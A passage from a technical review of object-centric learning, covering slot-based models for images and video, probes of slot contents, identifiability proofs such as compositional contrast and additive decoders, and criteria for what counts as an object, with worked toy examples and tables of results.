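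Seitzer and colleagues kept DINO fixed because training it together with the slots produced slots that did not focus on objects. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that existing methods need stable features because the slots are learning to reconstruct them. They propose an additional training branch to get around this requirement.

Feature reconstruction also makes a slot harder to inspect. A pixel decoder turns each slot into an image that a person can look at. DINOSAUR decodes slots into feature vectors instead, which leaves only the mask to look at. One of its two decoders doesn't produce a mask, because it rebuilds the patches one after another from all the slots together, so Seitzer and colleagues use that decoder's attention weights instead.

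Pretrained features also make it unclear how much Slot Attention itself contributes. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) removed every learned part of the grouping step, including the learned maps and the GRU. This left only the competition for patches and the weighted average, as in the red and blue example. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs, with DINO features and six slots, this version had an mBO of 0.37, compared with 0.38 for full Slot Attention. The gap was somewhat larger (0.32 against 0.35) when the masks came from the trained decoder instead of the grouping step.

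This suggests that much of the grouping is simple clustering of features that DINO has already made similar within each object. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one dataset, one pretrained network and three runs of each method. Soft k-means with ordinary distances did less well, reaching an mBO of 0.33 and tending to produce groups that were too coarse.

Another variant replaced the weighted average with a weighted sum, and all but a few of its slots gradually shrank to zero. In one example, only a cat slot and a background slot remained. This variant had an mBO of 0.19, but its FG-ARI of 0.50 was the highest of all, compared with 0.19 for full Slot Attention. Many Pascal VOC images contain one large object, which a single foreground slot groups perfectly, so a model can get a high FG-ARI on them while barely dividing the scene.

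### Keeping each object in the same slot

When Slot Attention runs separately on each frame of a video, every frame starts from new random slots, so an object can end up in a different slot each time. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with SAVi. A predictor, a small transformer in which the slots exchange information, estimates the next frame's slots from the current ones. Slot Attention then starts from these estimates and corrects them using the new image. If slot 3 held the ball, its estimate should already resemble the ball's features in the next frame, so slot 3 tends to take the ball again.

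For video, researchers compute FG-ARI over all frames at once, so it also penalises slots that swap objects. Suppose the two three-pixel objects appear in two frames, and the slots separate them perfectly in each frame but swap objects between frames. Each frame scores 1 on its own, but the whole video scores −0.1, slightly worse than chance. On CATER, a dataset of simple moving solids, Slot Attention applied to each frame separately scored 0.07 over whole videos, while SAVi scored 0.93.

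This result needed only pixel reconstruction, but more realistic scenes required extra help, so Kipf and colleagues trained SAVi to predict optical flow, the motion of each pixel between frames, and gave it a hint about each object's position in the first frame. With each object's centre as the hint, it scored 0.94 on simple shapes and 0.78 on scanned objects with photographic backgrounds. The hints also let someone choose which object a slot should follow, but they are a form of supervision because somebody has to supply the positions. *SAVi++* (2022) replaced optical flow with depth measurements for some of the pixels. *Causal-JEPA* calls SAVi a standard encoder in earlier object-centric world models and uses it with seven slots of 128 numbers each.

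*Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) introduces VideoSAUR, which combines SAVi's way of carrying slots forward with pretrained features. VideoSAUR uses common fate, the idea that things that move together belong together. It compares each patch's pretrained feature with those of every patch in a later frame, turns the similarities into probabilities, and trains the slots to predict them.

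Suppose a patch on a dog has a similarity of 0.9 with one patch in a later frame, 0.6 with another, and negative similarities with the rest. The method ignores the negative ones. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax puts 95% on the best match, so the task is close to tracking the patch. With a temperature of 1, the split is 57% to 43%, and the task is closer to finding similar patches. Intermediate settings worked best. Slots that group patches with the same motion make the prediction easier, because one slot can describe where all of them went. Matching similar patches also gives a training signal when nothing moves. On real videos, Zadaianchuk and colleagues got better results by adding DINOSAUR's feature reconstruction.

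Neither SAVi's loss nor VideoSAUR's directly requires a slot to stay with one object. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* introduces SlotContrast, which adds this requirement through the loss term described earlier. The term trains each slot to be more similar to itself in the next frame than to any other slot. Within one video, a model could satisfy the term by starting from very different slots and ignoring the images. To prevent this, SlotContrast also compares each slot with slots from other videos in the same training batch. The model starts every video with the same slots, so slot 2 in one video can differ from slot 2 in another only if the slots contain information about what each video shows.

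SlotContrast learns a fixed set of starting slots instead of drawing them at random, which helps different slots settle on different objects but means that slots can't be added later. On MOVi-C, with up to 11 objects in each scene, it scored an FG-ARI of 0.69 over whole videos, compared with 0.65 for VideoSAUR. Its mBO was lower, 0.33 against 0.39, so it separated the objects more consistently but outlined them less sharply. On real videos it scored higher than VideoSAUR on both measures, although its FG-ARI was only 0.38.

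### Predicting the next slots

In a rollout there are no new images, so the predictor has to run without the correction step. SAVi's predictor is limited here because, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Object-Centric Learning for Videos* (2024) points out, it uses only the slots from a single frame. It can account for a ball's speed only if those slots store it.

In *SlotFormer*, Wu, Dvornik and colleagues (2022) first train SAVi or a similar model, freeze it, and extract the slots from each frame. They then train a separate transformer to predict later slots from those of several past frames. With six frames and seven slots, for example, the transformer would receive 42 vectors. Each vector gets a code for its time step but none for its slot number, so the prediction doesn't depend on the order of the slots. The transformer outputs a change to each of the latest slots, which keeps each object in its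 place in the list during a rollout. They also train it on its own predictions, so that it learns to handle the errors that build up.

Wu and colleagues used CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding solids, to compare SlotFormer with a version that used image patches instead of slots. The slot version scored 0.11 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and the patch version scored 0.18 (lower is better). PredRNN, a model without objects, scored 0.17, but it did slightly better than SlotFormer on a pixel-by-pixel measure. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the measure, because PredRNN's frames were blurred and sometimes lost objects. SlotFormer's predicted masks overlapped more with the true ones than those of another slot model, a version of SAVi with a recurrent predictor (0.30 against 0.18), though the two had about the same FG-ARI.

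SlotFormer's attention handles each object's own motion together with its interactions with other objects. In one step, a slot can draw on its own past, on other objects in the present and on other objects several frames ago. No part of the network separately computes how a ball would have moved with nothing near it. *Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions* (2023) separates the two, using attention over time for each object's own motion and attention between objects for their interactions.

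The separation lets researchers look for interactions in a specific part of the network. But softmax attention, like C-SWM's messages, links every pair of slots, whether or not the objects interact.

### What a slot contains

FG-ARI and mBO measure only the masks, not what the slot vectors contain. A slot's mask could outline a ball perfectly while its vector stores nothing about the ball's speed. The vector could also store information about a neighbouring ball, since SAVi's predictor passes information between slots before each correction.

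The most direct evidence about what slots contain comes from probes. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) probed several unsupervised models on five datasets of multi-object scenes. Slots were generally useful for predicting object properties, and predictions were better for models with better masks and lower reconstruction error. Good masks were therefore a reasonable guide to useful slot contents in these scenes, although a strong correlation does not show that every property is present or easy to read.

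Dittadi and colleagues also tested the models on changes unseen in training. When one object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape, predictions for the other objects hardly got worse, as expected if each slot describes its own object. The effects of cropping, occlusion or extra objects varied much more between models. They said that a fairer comparison with models without slots was still needed, and Saanum and colleagues later showed why such a comparison matters by probing a model without slots.

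These probes date from before feature reconstruction became common, and more recent tests often measure how useful slots are for a task. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026), Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues kept the world model and planner the same and varied only the quality of the slots. Planning success on a block-pushing task rose closely with both FG-ARI and mBO, then levelled off. They caution that the scores are less informative when the relevant objects are small, since a badly placed slot on a small cube can make a robot fail while barely changing the average score.

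Another approach is to give the properties their own entries. Invariant Slot Attention, which Akan (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios*, uses for video, separates an object's identity from its pose. Deep Latent Particles (DLP) goes further and replaces slots with particles. In its version for video, DDLP, each particle has separate entries for position in the image, depth, scale, transparency and appearance, as Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, describe:

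z^k = (z_p, z_d, z_s, z_τ, z_f)

A person can read the position z_p directly, whereas reading position from an ordinary slot requires a probe. This format is close to the what-where-presence format of Attend-Infer-Repeat, which later slot models dropped. The appearance entry z_f is still a vector of unlabeled learned numbers, and a single position and scale describe a compact object better than a rope or a winding road.

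A labelled entry can also be wrong. Ferraro and colleagues built an agent that uses these particles and examined 39 moments at which a robot arm touched an object. The object's position, scale and appearance entries began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was only near it, so the position entry showed the object moving before anything had touched it.

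## Can it be proved that slots recover the true objects?

Probes and mask scores can check slots only on scenes whose true objects are already known. A proof could show that any model meeting certain conditions must put each object in its own slot, even in unlabelled scenes. Since 2023, researchers have published several such proofs, mostly for still images. Each relies on assumptions about how objects appear in images that everyday scenes often violate.

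### Why images alone cannot settle it

In the two-block example, a latent state that stored the sum and difference of the two positions predicted as well as one that stored the positions themselves. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about images. If a model stores the true latent in scrambled form and its decoder unscrambles it before drawing, the model produces exactly the same images as the true decoder, so we cannot tell the two apart by collecting more images.

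Assuming that the true factors are statistically independent does not help. Suppose the positions of the two blocks, p_1 and p_2, are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (p_1 + p_2)/√2 and (p_1 − p_2)/√2 are also independent and follow that same curve, so statistics cannot distinguish these mixtures from the true positions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear independent component analysis, the task of recovering independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture, has no unique solution. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about learning separate factors from unlabelled data.

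A proof therefore has to make assumptions about either how the true factors are distributed or how the decoder turns them into images. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) chose to make assumptions about the decoder. They point out that a coffee cup makes a table more likely even though the two are separate objects, so independence describes objects poorly. Their result allows any dependence between objects as long as every combination of their properties can occur, and they believe it is the first of its kind for objects.

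### What the proofs aim to show

Brady and colleagues describe a scene by K true slots, z = (z^1, …, z^K), each containing M numbers. A generator f turns z into the image x = f(z), and the model's encoder ĝ computes the learned slots ẑ = ĝ(x). The model achieves slot identifiability if, for every true slot k, there is exactly one learned slot j and a function h_k such that

ẑ^j = h_k(z^k) for every scene z.

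The function h_k must be a diffeomorphism, a smooth function with a smooth inverse. In words, each learned slot contains everything about one object and nothing about the others, although the slots may come in a different order and each may encode its contents in its own way.

With two blocks, a model could store ten times block 2's position in slot 1 and the negative of block 1's position in slot 2 and still satisfy slot identifiability, but a model that stored the sum of the two positions in slot 1 and their difference in slot 2 would not. Slot identifiability therefore concerns only binding, and a person might still be unable to read a slot's contents.

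### One slot for each pixel, and no slot with two objects

Brady and colleagues assume two things about the generator. The first is that it is *compositional*, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one slot. Formally, for each pixel n, the derivative ∂f_n/∂z^k can be nonzero for at most one k. The pixels that depend on a slot can change from scene to scene, since objects move.

Compositionality stops two slots from drawing the same pixel, but it doesn't stop one slot from drawing two objects. The generator must therefore also be *irreducible*. To define this, Brady and colleagues use the rank of a group of pixels, which is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the slot can change those pixels. For every way of dividing a slot's pixels into two groups, S_1 and S_2, they require that

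rank(S_1 and S_2 together) < rank(S_1) + rank(S_2).

The two halves of a car satisfy this because they share the car's position, so drawing them together takes fewer numbers than drawing each half separately. If a slot held separate numbers for two unrelated balls, the ranks would add up, and the slot would count as two objects. This definition identifies an object by the information its parts share, and it is one of several competing definitions.

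By the theorem, a model achieves slot identifiability if the generator has both properties, the model's decoder is compositional, and its encoder and decoder invert each other exactly. The learned latent must also have as many dimensions as the true one.

To measure how far a decoder f̂ is from compositional, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast:

C = Σ_n Σ_{k<j} ‖∂f̂_n/∂ẑ^k‖ · ‖∂f̂_n/∂ẑ^j‖

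C is the sum, over all pixels and all pairs of slots, of the pixel's sensitivity to one slot times its sensitivity to the other. Each product is zero unless the pixel depends on both slots, so C is zero everywhere exactly when the decoder is compositional, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one slot.

### A four-pixel image

Suppose an image has four pixels and two objects, A and B, each described by one number, its brightness (a for A, b for B). A covers pixels 1 and 2, B covers pixels 3 and 4, and the image is (a, 2a, b, 3b). The generator is compositional. It is also irreducible, because pixels 1 and 2 have rank 1 each and rank 1 together, and so do pixels 3 and 4.

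A model that stores a in one slot and b in the other has derivatives (1, 2, 0, 0) for the first slot and (0, 0, 1, 3) for the second, so all four products are zero and the contrast is 0. A second model stores the sum s = a + b in one slot and the difference d = a − b in the other. Its decoder can still reproduce the image exactly, as ((s + d)/2, s + d, (s − d)/2, 3(s − d)/2), but every pixel depends on both slots. The absolute values of the derivatives are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for each slot, so the contrast is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 3.75.

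If object A becomes a transparent sheet that also covers pixel 3, that pixel shows the average of the two brightnesses, (a + b)/2. Its derivative with respect to each slot is then 0.5, even in the model with one object in each slot.

| Scene | Stored in the two slots | Products at pixels 1 to 4 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate objects | a and b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Separate objects | a + b and a − b | 0.25, 1, 0.25, 2.25 | 3.75 |
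| Transparent sheet over pixel 3 | a and b | 0, 0, 0.25, 0 | 0.25 |

In the scene with the sheet, no accurate model with two one-number slots can reach zero. Pixel 1 shows only A, pixel 4 shows only B, and pixel 3 shows a mixture of the two. If each pixel depended on just one slot, two of these three pixels would depend on the same slot, and the value of one would determine the value of the other. No two of these pixels are related in this way, so the theorem does not apply to the scene.

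The separate objects also show why the theorem holds. Suppose a model mixed the objects but stayed compositional, using slot 1 to draw pixels 1 and 3 and slot 2 to draw pixels 2 and 4. Slot 1 would have to store two numbers, a and b, but it has room for only one, and slot 2 would have the same problem. Because the parts of an object share information, splitting objects across slots means storing some of it twice, and the latent has no spare capacity. The model must either lose information it needs to redraw the image or let a pixel depend on more than one slot. Brady and colleagues' full proof uses the same contradiction for any number of slots.

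### Clean masks with mixed slots

Brady and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data that met its assumptions. They drew random slots of three numbers, passed each one through the same small network to get 20 outputs, and joined the outputs together. They trained 180 models with two, three or five slots and different weights on the contrast. To score a model, they measured how well each true slot could be predicted from its best-matching learned slot, then subtracted how well that learned slot predicted any other object. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, and those that did not reach a low contrast scored lower. The pattern was similar when the true slots depended on each other, but the researchers had to drop the subtraction from the score because related objects predict each other even in a perfect model.

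They then trained MONet, Slot Attention and a simpler autoencoder on images of two to four coloured shapes. They did not train on the contrast, because that requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models. The contrast fell during training anyway, and models with a lower contrast and lower reconstruction error generally matched the objects better. The raw contrast can mislead, since a model that multiplies all its latent values by ten cuts every derivative to a tenth and the contrast to a hundredth without separating the objects any better. To avoid this, they divided each pixel's derivatives by their average across slots.

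These models had four slots of 16 numbers each, 64 in total, but four objects with five properties need only 20. This breaks the theorem's condition on capacity, and most slot models break it in the same way. In all three kinds of model, the slots contained information about a second object, even when they described their main object well. The amount of this information was only weakly related to the contrast and the reconstruction error.

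The four-pixel image shows how this can happen. If slot 1 stores (a, b), slot 2 stores (b, 0), and the decoder uses only the first number in each slot, the image and masks are perfect and the contrast is zero, yet slot 1 contains everything about object B. Brady and colleagues suggest that successful models similarly have decoders that ignore the extra information. Their probes show that the information is present, but they did not test directly whether the decoders ignore it.

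In a world model, the transition model and the policy receive the whole slot, including any part that the decoder ignores. A person who sees that slot 1's mask covers only the red ball could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model's decisions about slot 1 concern the red ball. This can happen even when the FG-ARI is 1.

### Allowing objects to affect the same pixel

Lachapelle and colleagues replaced the requirement of one slot for each pixel with a weaker one. In an additive decoder, each slot produces its own image, and the final image is their sum:

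f(z) = Σ_k f^k(z^k)

The transparent sheet fits this form, since pixel 3 is a/2 plus b/2. But additivity alone cannot separate the objects. In the four-pixel image, the version that stores the sum and difference is also additive, because it adds an image that depends on s to one that depends on d.

Lachapelle and colleagues therefore also require the object images to be "sufficiently nonlinear". Suppose two balls move along a line and a model stores the sum s and difference d of their positions, so the first ball is at (s + d)/2. As that ball crosses a pixel, the pixel brightens and then darkens, so its brightness is a curved function of the ball's position. The model would have to produce this brightness by adding a function of s to a function of d, which is possible only if the curvatures of the two balls' images cancel at every pixel. The condition rules that out. The proof then guarantees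 that the slots separate the objects, again up to slot order and a code within each slot. It also covers nearly any set of possible scenes, so the training images don't need to include every combination.

Slot Attention's standard decoder is not additive, however. Its masks add up to 1 at each pixel, so raising one slot's share lowers the others'. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover these decoders, but they hope the simpler case still helps to explain them.

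*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) requires parts of the same object to interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. The complexity of an interaction depends on the derivatives of the image. At order 0, two objects never affect the same pixel. At order 1, they can both affect a pixel, but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other. At order 2, one object can change the pixel's response to the other, within limits.

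A shadow needs order 2. Suppose a is now the share of light that gets past object A, and pixel 3 shows a × b. When A blocks half the light, a change in B's brightness has half the effect on the pixel. Additive decoders cannot represent this product. If objects interact at order 2 or below, the image must have the form

f(z) = Σ_k f^k(z^k) + Σ_α c_α z^α

where the second sum contains products of at most two latent numbers. An object's own parts must then interact at order 3, which the linear four-pixel objects don't do, so this example shows only the kind of overlap that the theory permits.

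Brady and colleagues (2024) consider scenes that meet this requirement and some technical conditions. They prove that any invertible model that keeps the interactions between its slots within the same order must put each true object in its own slot, though the order of the slots and the way each slot encodes its object can differ. Their proof covers orders 0, 1 and 2, and they expect the same strategy to work for higher orders. Order 0 gives the 2023 theorem, and order 1 gives Lachapelle and colleagues' result.

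To apply the idea to images, they trained an autoencoder built from transformers, with two penalties. One penalizes attention from a pixel to several slots, as a substitute for the compositional contrast that takes less compute. The other is the standard penalty from variational autoencoders, which penalizes the use of unnecessary latent numbers. They report two scores based on the decoder's derivatives. J-ARI groups pixels by the slot that affects them most, and the Jacobian interaction score (JIS) is 100% when only one slot affects each pixel. Sprites contains simple shapes that rarely overlap, and CLEVR6 contains rendered solids with shadows and reflections.

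| Encoder and decoder | Sprites J-ARI | Sprites JIS | CLEVR6 J-ARI | CLEVR6 JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, decoding each slot separately | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, transformer decoder | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformers, no penalties | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformers, capacity penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
| Transformers, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

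All scores are percentages averaged over three runs. Most of the improvement came from the capacity penalty, which fits the role of spare capacity in the proofs. The interaction penalty alone lowered J-ARI on CLEVR6 to 79.2, with large differences between runs. Slot Attention with separate decoding has the highest JIS on CLEVR6, but it failed to reproduce reflections between objects. The model with both penalties reproduced them, so a perfect JIS is the wrong target for scenes with reflections. Neither score would detect hidden information like that in the 2023 models, because both measure only the information the decoder uses.

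Other proofs restrict the distribution of the slots instead of the decoder. Brady and colleagues (2024) place Kori and colleagues' probabilistic version of Slot Attention (2024) in this group. They point out that such assumptions can be enough to separate objects in familiar scenes, but cannot guarantee that a model will handle new combinations of those objects.

### New combinations of familiar objects

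To handle new combinations of objects, the decoder has to generate images that were not in the training data, and the encoder has to map those images back to slots. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that additive decoders can do the first. For example, if the training images show each of two balls at every height, but never both high up at once, an additive decoder can still generate an image with both high up, because it draws each ball separately and adds the results.

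To read a world model's latent state, however, a person depends on the encoder. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, show that the encoder can fail on an image that the decoder draws correctly, because training never checked the two together on such images. To fix this, they take the slots from two training images, swap some of them to form a new combination z′, decode it, and encode the result again. The extra loss is

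L_cons = E ‖ĝ(f̂(z′)) − z′‖²

which is zero when the encoder recovers the slots that went into the image. They call this compositional consistency. They prove that a model with no reconstruction error and no consistency loss will separate objects in every combination of familiar objects, if it also has an additive, compositional decoder and the scenes meet the 2023 assumptions.

To test this, they made images of two shapes that never overlapped, and trained only on scenes where the properties of the two shapes were closely linked. They then tested the model on all other combinations. The scores below are R² for predicting the true objects from the slots and for reconstructing the image:

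| Slot Attention model | Objects, familiar scenes | Objects, new combinations | Images, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same with fixed starting slots | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

All four versions looked equally good on familiar scenes, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference. The additive decoder alone barely changed the score (0.81 to 0.83, where the standard model's score varied by about 0.09 between runs), as expected if the encoder was the weak part. Fixed starting slots helped because Slot Attention's random start can give different slots for the same image, which makes the consistency loss hard to reduce.

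Wiedemer and colleagues are cautious about more complex scenes, where swapping slots at random could, for example, produce an image with two backgrounds. This test also measured how much information each slot contained about its own object, without subtracting what it contained about the other object.

### Occlusion, reflections, contact and identical objects

When one object partly hides another, most pixels still show only one of them. Pixels along the border depend on both, because a small movement of the front object reveals or covers part of the one behind. Brady and colleagues (2023) list this as a gap in their theory. Additive decoders do not solve it, because the front object replaces what is behind it instead of adding to it. The 2024 result does not cover it in general, since a border pixel changes abruptly as the front object moves, and a product of two latent numbers cannot describe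 an abrupt change. A completely hidden object causes a more basic problem. It can move without changing the image, so no encoder can recover its position from that image alone.

Reflections violate the 2023 assumptions because a pixel on a shiny cube can depend on both the cube and a cylinder beside it. The later proofs allow this when the reflection adds light to the pixel or scales it in a simple way. A reflection that slides and bends as both objects move does not fit the formula those proofs assume. The transformer model reproduced CLEVR6's reflections in experiments, but this does not follow from the theorem.

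Two blocks that touch without overlapping cause no problem at the pixel level, but the 2023 theorem also assumes that every combination of positions can occur, and solid objects cannot occupy the same place. Wiedemer and colleagues require the set of possible scenes to be convex, meaning that any scene halfway between two possible scenes is also possible. Two blocks on a line satisfy this if block 1 always stays on the left. If they can appear in either order, the possible scenes form two groups with no continuous movement between them. Brady and colleagues (2024) exclude such cases because their proof would not rule out a model that stores block 1 in slot 1 when it is on the left and in slot 2 when it is on the right. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem requires positions to vary continuously, so it does not cover objects that can only occupy the cells of a grid, as in C-SWM's test worlds.

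All of these decoder-based proofs assume that different latent states produce different images. Identical objects break this assumption. If two blue balls swap places, the true slots change but the image does not. *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on an earlier method that encodes the whole image as one vector. When each ball had its own colour, the correlation between the learned and true properties was almost 1. When the colours were random, it was at most 1/k for k balls, or 0.25 for four.

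Mansouri and colleagues also describe what happens when identical balls move. If four of them sit at the corners of a square that slowly turns by 90 degrees, the final image is identical to the first, so an encoder that uses one image at a time must produce the same slots for both. But each ball has moved to the next corner, so at least one slot must have jumped from one ball to another along the way. Better training on single images cannot remove this form of identity drift.

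Their solution treats the slots as an unordered set and uses a version of Slot Attention that can make such jumps. The model trains on pairs of images in which one property of one object has changed by a known amount, and it matches slots between the images to find that object. Besides separating the objects, the model can use this supervision to recover each of their properties up to scale and offset. Since all slots share the same encoder, the model also learns about the others from a change to one object. For four balls with two coordinates each, an encoder that outputs a single vector needs eight kinds of change, while the object-centric encoder needs two.

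### What time and actions add

The theorems about decoders treat each image separately. Brady and colleagues' 2023 result keeps each object in the same slot across all images, but only because it assumes the true objects have a fixed order. Real scenes have no such order, and their generator gives the same image however the objects are numbered.

In practice, world models handle this with design choices. For example, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) starts Slot Attention at each step from the previous step's slots, unless it uses a video model such as SlotContrast that already tracks objects. This encourages an object to stay in its slot but does not guarantee it. Memory still provides information that a single image lacks, since a model that has followed the turning square can identify which ball ended up at which corner.

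Actions can help too, because different parts of the world respond to them in different ways. In *I Act Therefore I Am* (September 2026), Liu, Huang and Shi ask when a JEPA, which predicts encodings instead of pixels, recovers the true variables behind its observations. They assume a world of d variables, where each variable's next value depends on the action, some of the variables' previous values and its own random noise. The observation is a smooth, invertible function of all d variables.

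They train the encoder and transition model to predict the next latent state while keeping the latent states spread out, so that the encoder does not discard information. They show that this preserves everything needed for prediction but may still leave the variables mixed, for example by a rotation. Storing the sum and difference of two positions, each divided by √2, mixes them by a rotation combined with a reflection, so good prediction does not solve the two-block problem here either.

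To rule out mixing, Liu and colleagues require at least 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ enough. Each action gives a probability curve for the next value of each variable, and the condition concerns the slope and curvature of the logarithm of that curve. If the noise follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, these are

slope = −(s − μ)/σ², curvature = −1/σ²

where s is the variable's next value. The 2d slopes and curvatures must change in 2d independent ways as the action changes. The theorem then states that each number in the learned latent state corresponds to exactly one true variable, up to the order of the variables and an invertible relabelling of each.

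For two blocks on a line, d is 2, so the condition requires at least five actions. If the actions push the blocks by different amounts but the noise is always the same, only μ changes. The curvatures are then the same for every action, and the condition fails however many actions there are. Actions must also change how uncertain the outcome is, as when harder pushes have less predictable results. The condition is sufficient for recovery, and other conditions may be too, but ordinary robot commands will not necessarily meet this one. Worlds without randomness, such as C-SWM's grids, do not fit the setting.

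In the experiments, the method recovered the variables when the conditions held and still worked when they were moderately violated. Liu and colleagues also report better recovery on visual benchmarks. To keep the latent states spread out in practice, they use other transitions from the same training batch as contrasting examples, much as C-SWM uses random states.

The theorem is stronger than slot identifiability in that it recovers individual variables, not just groups of them. But it does not cover slots. For five objects with four properties each, it would require at least 41 suitably different actions and recover 20 numbers in an unknown order, without showing which four describe the same object. It also assumes an invertible observation, so hidden and identical objects still cause the same problems.

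## What counts as one object?

The scores and proofs described so far assume that a scene has one correct set of objects. This assumption fails for a tree, since the tree, its branches and its leaves can all reasonably count as objects. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, point out that the right level depends on the task, since counting trees and counting leaves require different divisions. They argue that dividing an image into objects is ill-defined without some further signal. A slot model still has to divide the image, so what counts as an object ends up depending on design choices such as the number of slots.

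### Five criteria and four hard cases

Psychologists have studied one criterion, shared motion, for decades. In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-old infants a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The infants then looked longer at two separate pieces than at a complete rod, which suggests they had seen the two visible ends as one object. They showed no such preference if the rod had stayed still. Spelke later described the objects infants recognise as connected, bounded things that move as wholes. VideoSAUR's common-fate training uses a similar cue.

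Slot Attention separates objects in a single image by visual similarity. An agent could also use its own actions, counting anything it can move separately as a separate object. A model could instead use statistical independence, treating two things as separate objects if their properties vary independently across the data. Or it could separate only what the agent needs to tell apart for its task.

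The table applies each criterion to four awkward cases. The answers follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

| Criterion | Gripper holding a cup | Stack of blocks | Snake in a video game | Cloud of smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared motion | One object during the grip, two before and after | One if the whole stack slides, several if the top block lifts off | Not one object, because the middle of the body stays still | None, because the parts drift apart |
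| Visual similarity | Two | One if the blocks look alike, several if their colours differ | One | One, with no clear edge |
| Response to actions | One until the gripper opens | Depends on whether the agent can lift single blocks | One | None that a gripper can move |
| Statistical independence | Two, over many recordings | One if the data contain only complete stacks | One | No clear boundary |
| Relevance to a task | One for avoiding obstacles, two for pouring | One for driving around it, several for building | Head and body, since the head must not hit the body | One region to avoid |

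The snake fails the motion test, although any player would call it one object. At each step, the game adds a cell at the front and removes one at the back, and the cells in between don't move.

No criterion gives a stable answer in every case, and some answers depend on the agent or the data instead of the scene. A robot that can only push would have no reason to treat the stack as several objects, but one that can lift would have a reason to. The gripper and cup are easier, because a model can keep them in two slots and represent the grip as a relation between them. Smoke has no natural edges, so any slot that describes it has an arbitrary boundary.

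### The number of slots

When a model gets an object count wrong, it can spread one object over several slots (fragmentation) or put several objects in one slot (merging). FG-ARI drops in both cases without showing which one happened. To separate them, Zimmermann and colleagues split the score in two. They use the same pair counts as FG-ARI (S for pairs that the labels and the slots both group, P for the labels, Q for the slots and E for chance):

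precision = (S − E) / (Q − E)

recall = (S − E) / (P − E)

Low precision indicates merging, where a slot contains pixels from different objects, and low recall indicates fragmentation, where an object's pixels end up in different slots. FG-ARI is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 225 combinations of slot numbers in training and inference on CLEVR, the full dataset behind CLEVR6, with three training runs for each. The scenes contain up to ten objects, so a model needs eleven slots, including one for the background. Training with many more slots kept precision high but lowered recall, because the model split objects into parts, some of them sensible, such as the sides of a cube. Training with too few slots lowered both scores, so the model was merging some objects and splitting others.

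Changing the number of slots after training did not make up for training with the wrong number. On another dataset, MOVi-A, a video model trained with four slots did worse than models with more slots, even on scenes with three objects, where four slots were enough for the objects and the background. Models trained with about the right number were much less sensitive, and adding slots afterwards made little difference. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore suggest training on data where the maximum number of objects is known, then adding slots for real scenes.

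Without labels, the right number is hard to find from reconstruction quality, because a model that cuts every cube into its sides can still redraw the scene very well. Reconstruction quality correlated at 0.88 with precision but only 0.45 with FG-ARI.

The training objective also mattered. Models trained to draw a scene from a new camera position, rather than redraw the same view, did much better with spare slots. Their recall fell noticeably only at the extreme of 48 slots for scenes that needed five. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that splitting an object gives no advantage under this objective because its parts never vary independently between views. If they are right, the objective builds in something like the independence criterion from the table.

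### The same slots with different labels

The six-pixel example can be scored again with different labels. The model that split one of the two objects had an FG-ARI of about 0.71 against labels for the whole objects. If the labels treat the two parts as separate objects, the same slots match them perfectly and score 1. A model that keeps both objects whole then gets the 0.71:

| Slots | Labels | Precision | Recall | FG-ARI |
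|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object split | Two whole objects | 1 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Both objects whole | Two whole objects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One object split | Parts labelled separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both objects whole | Parts labelled separately | 0.55 | 1 | 0.71 |

Changing the labels reverses the ranking of the two models and turns a fragmentation error into a merging error. Neither model has changed.

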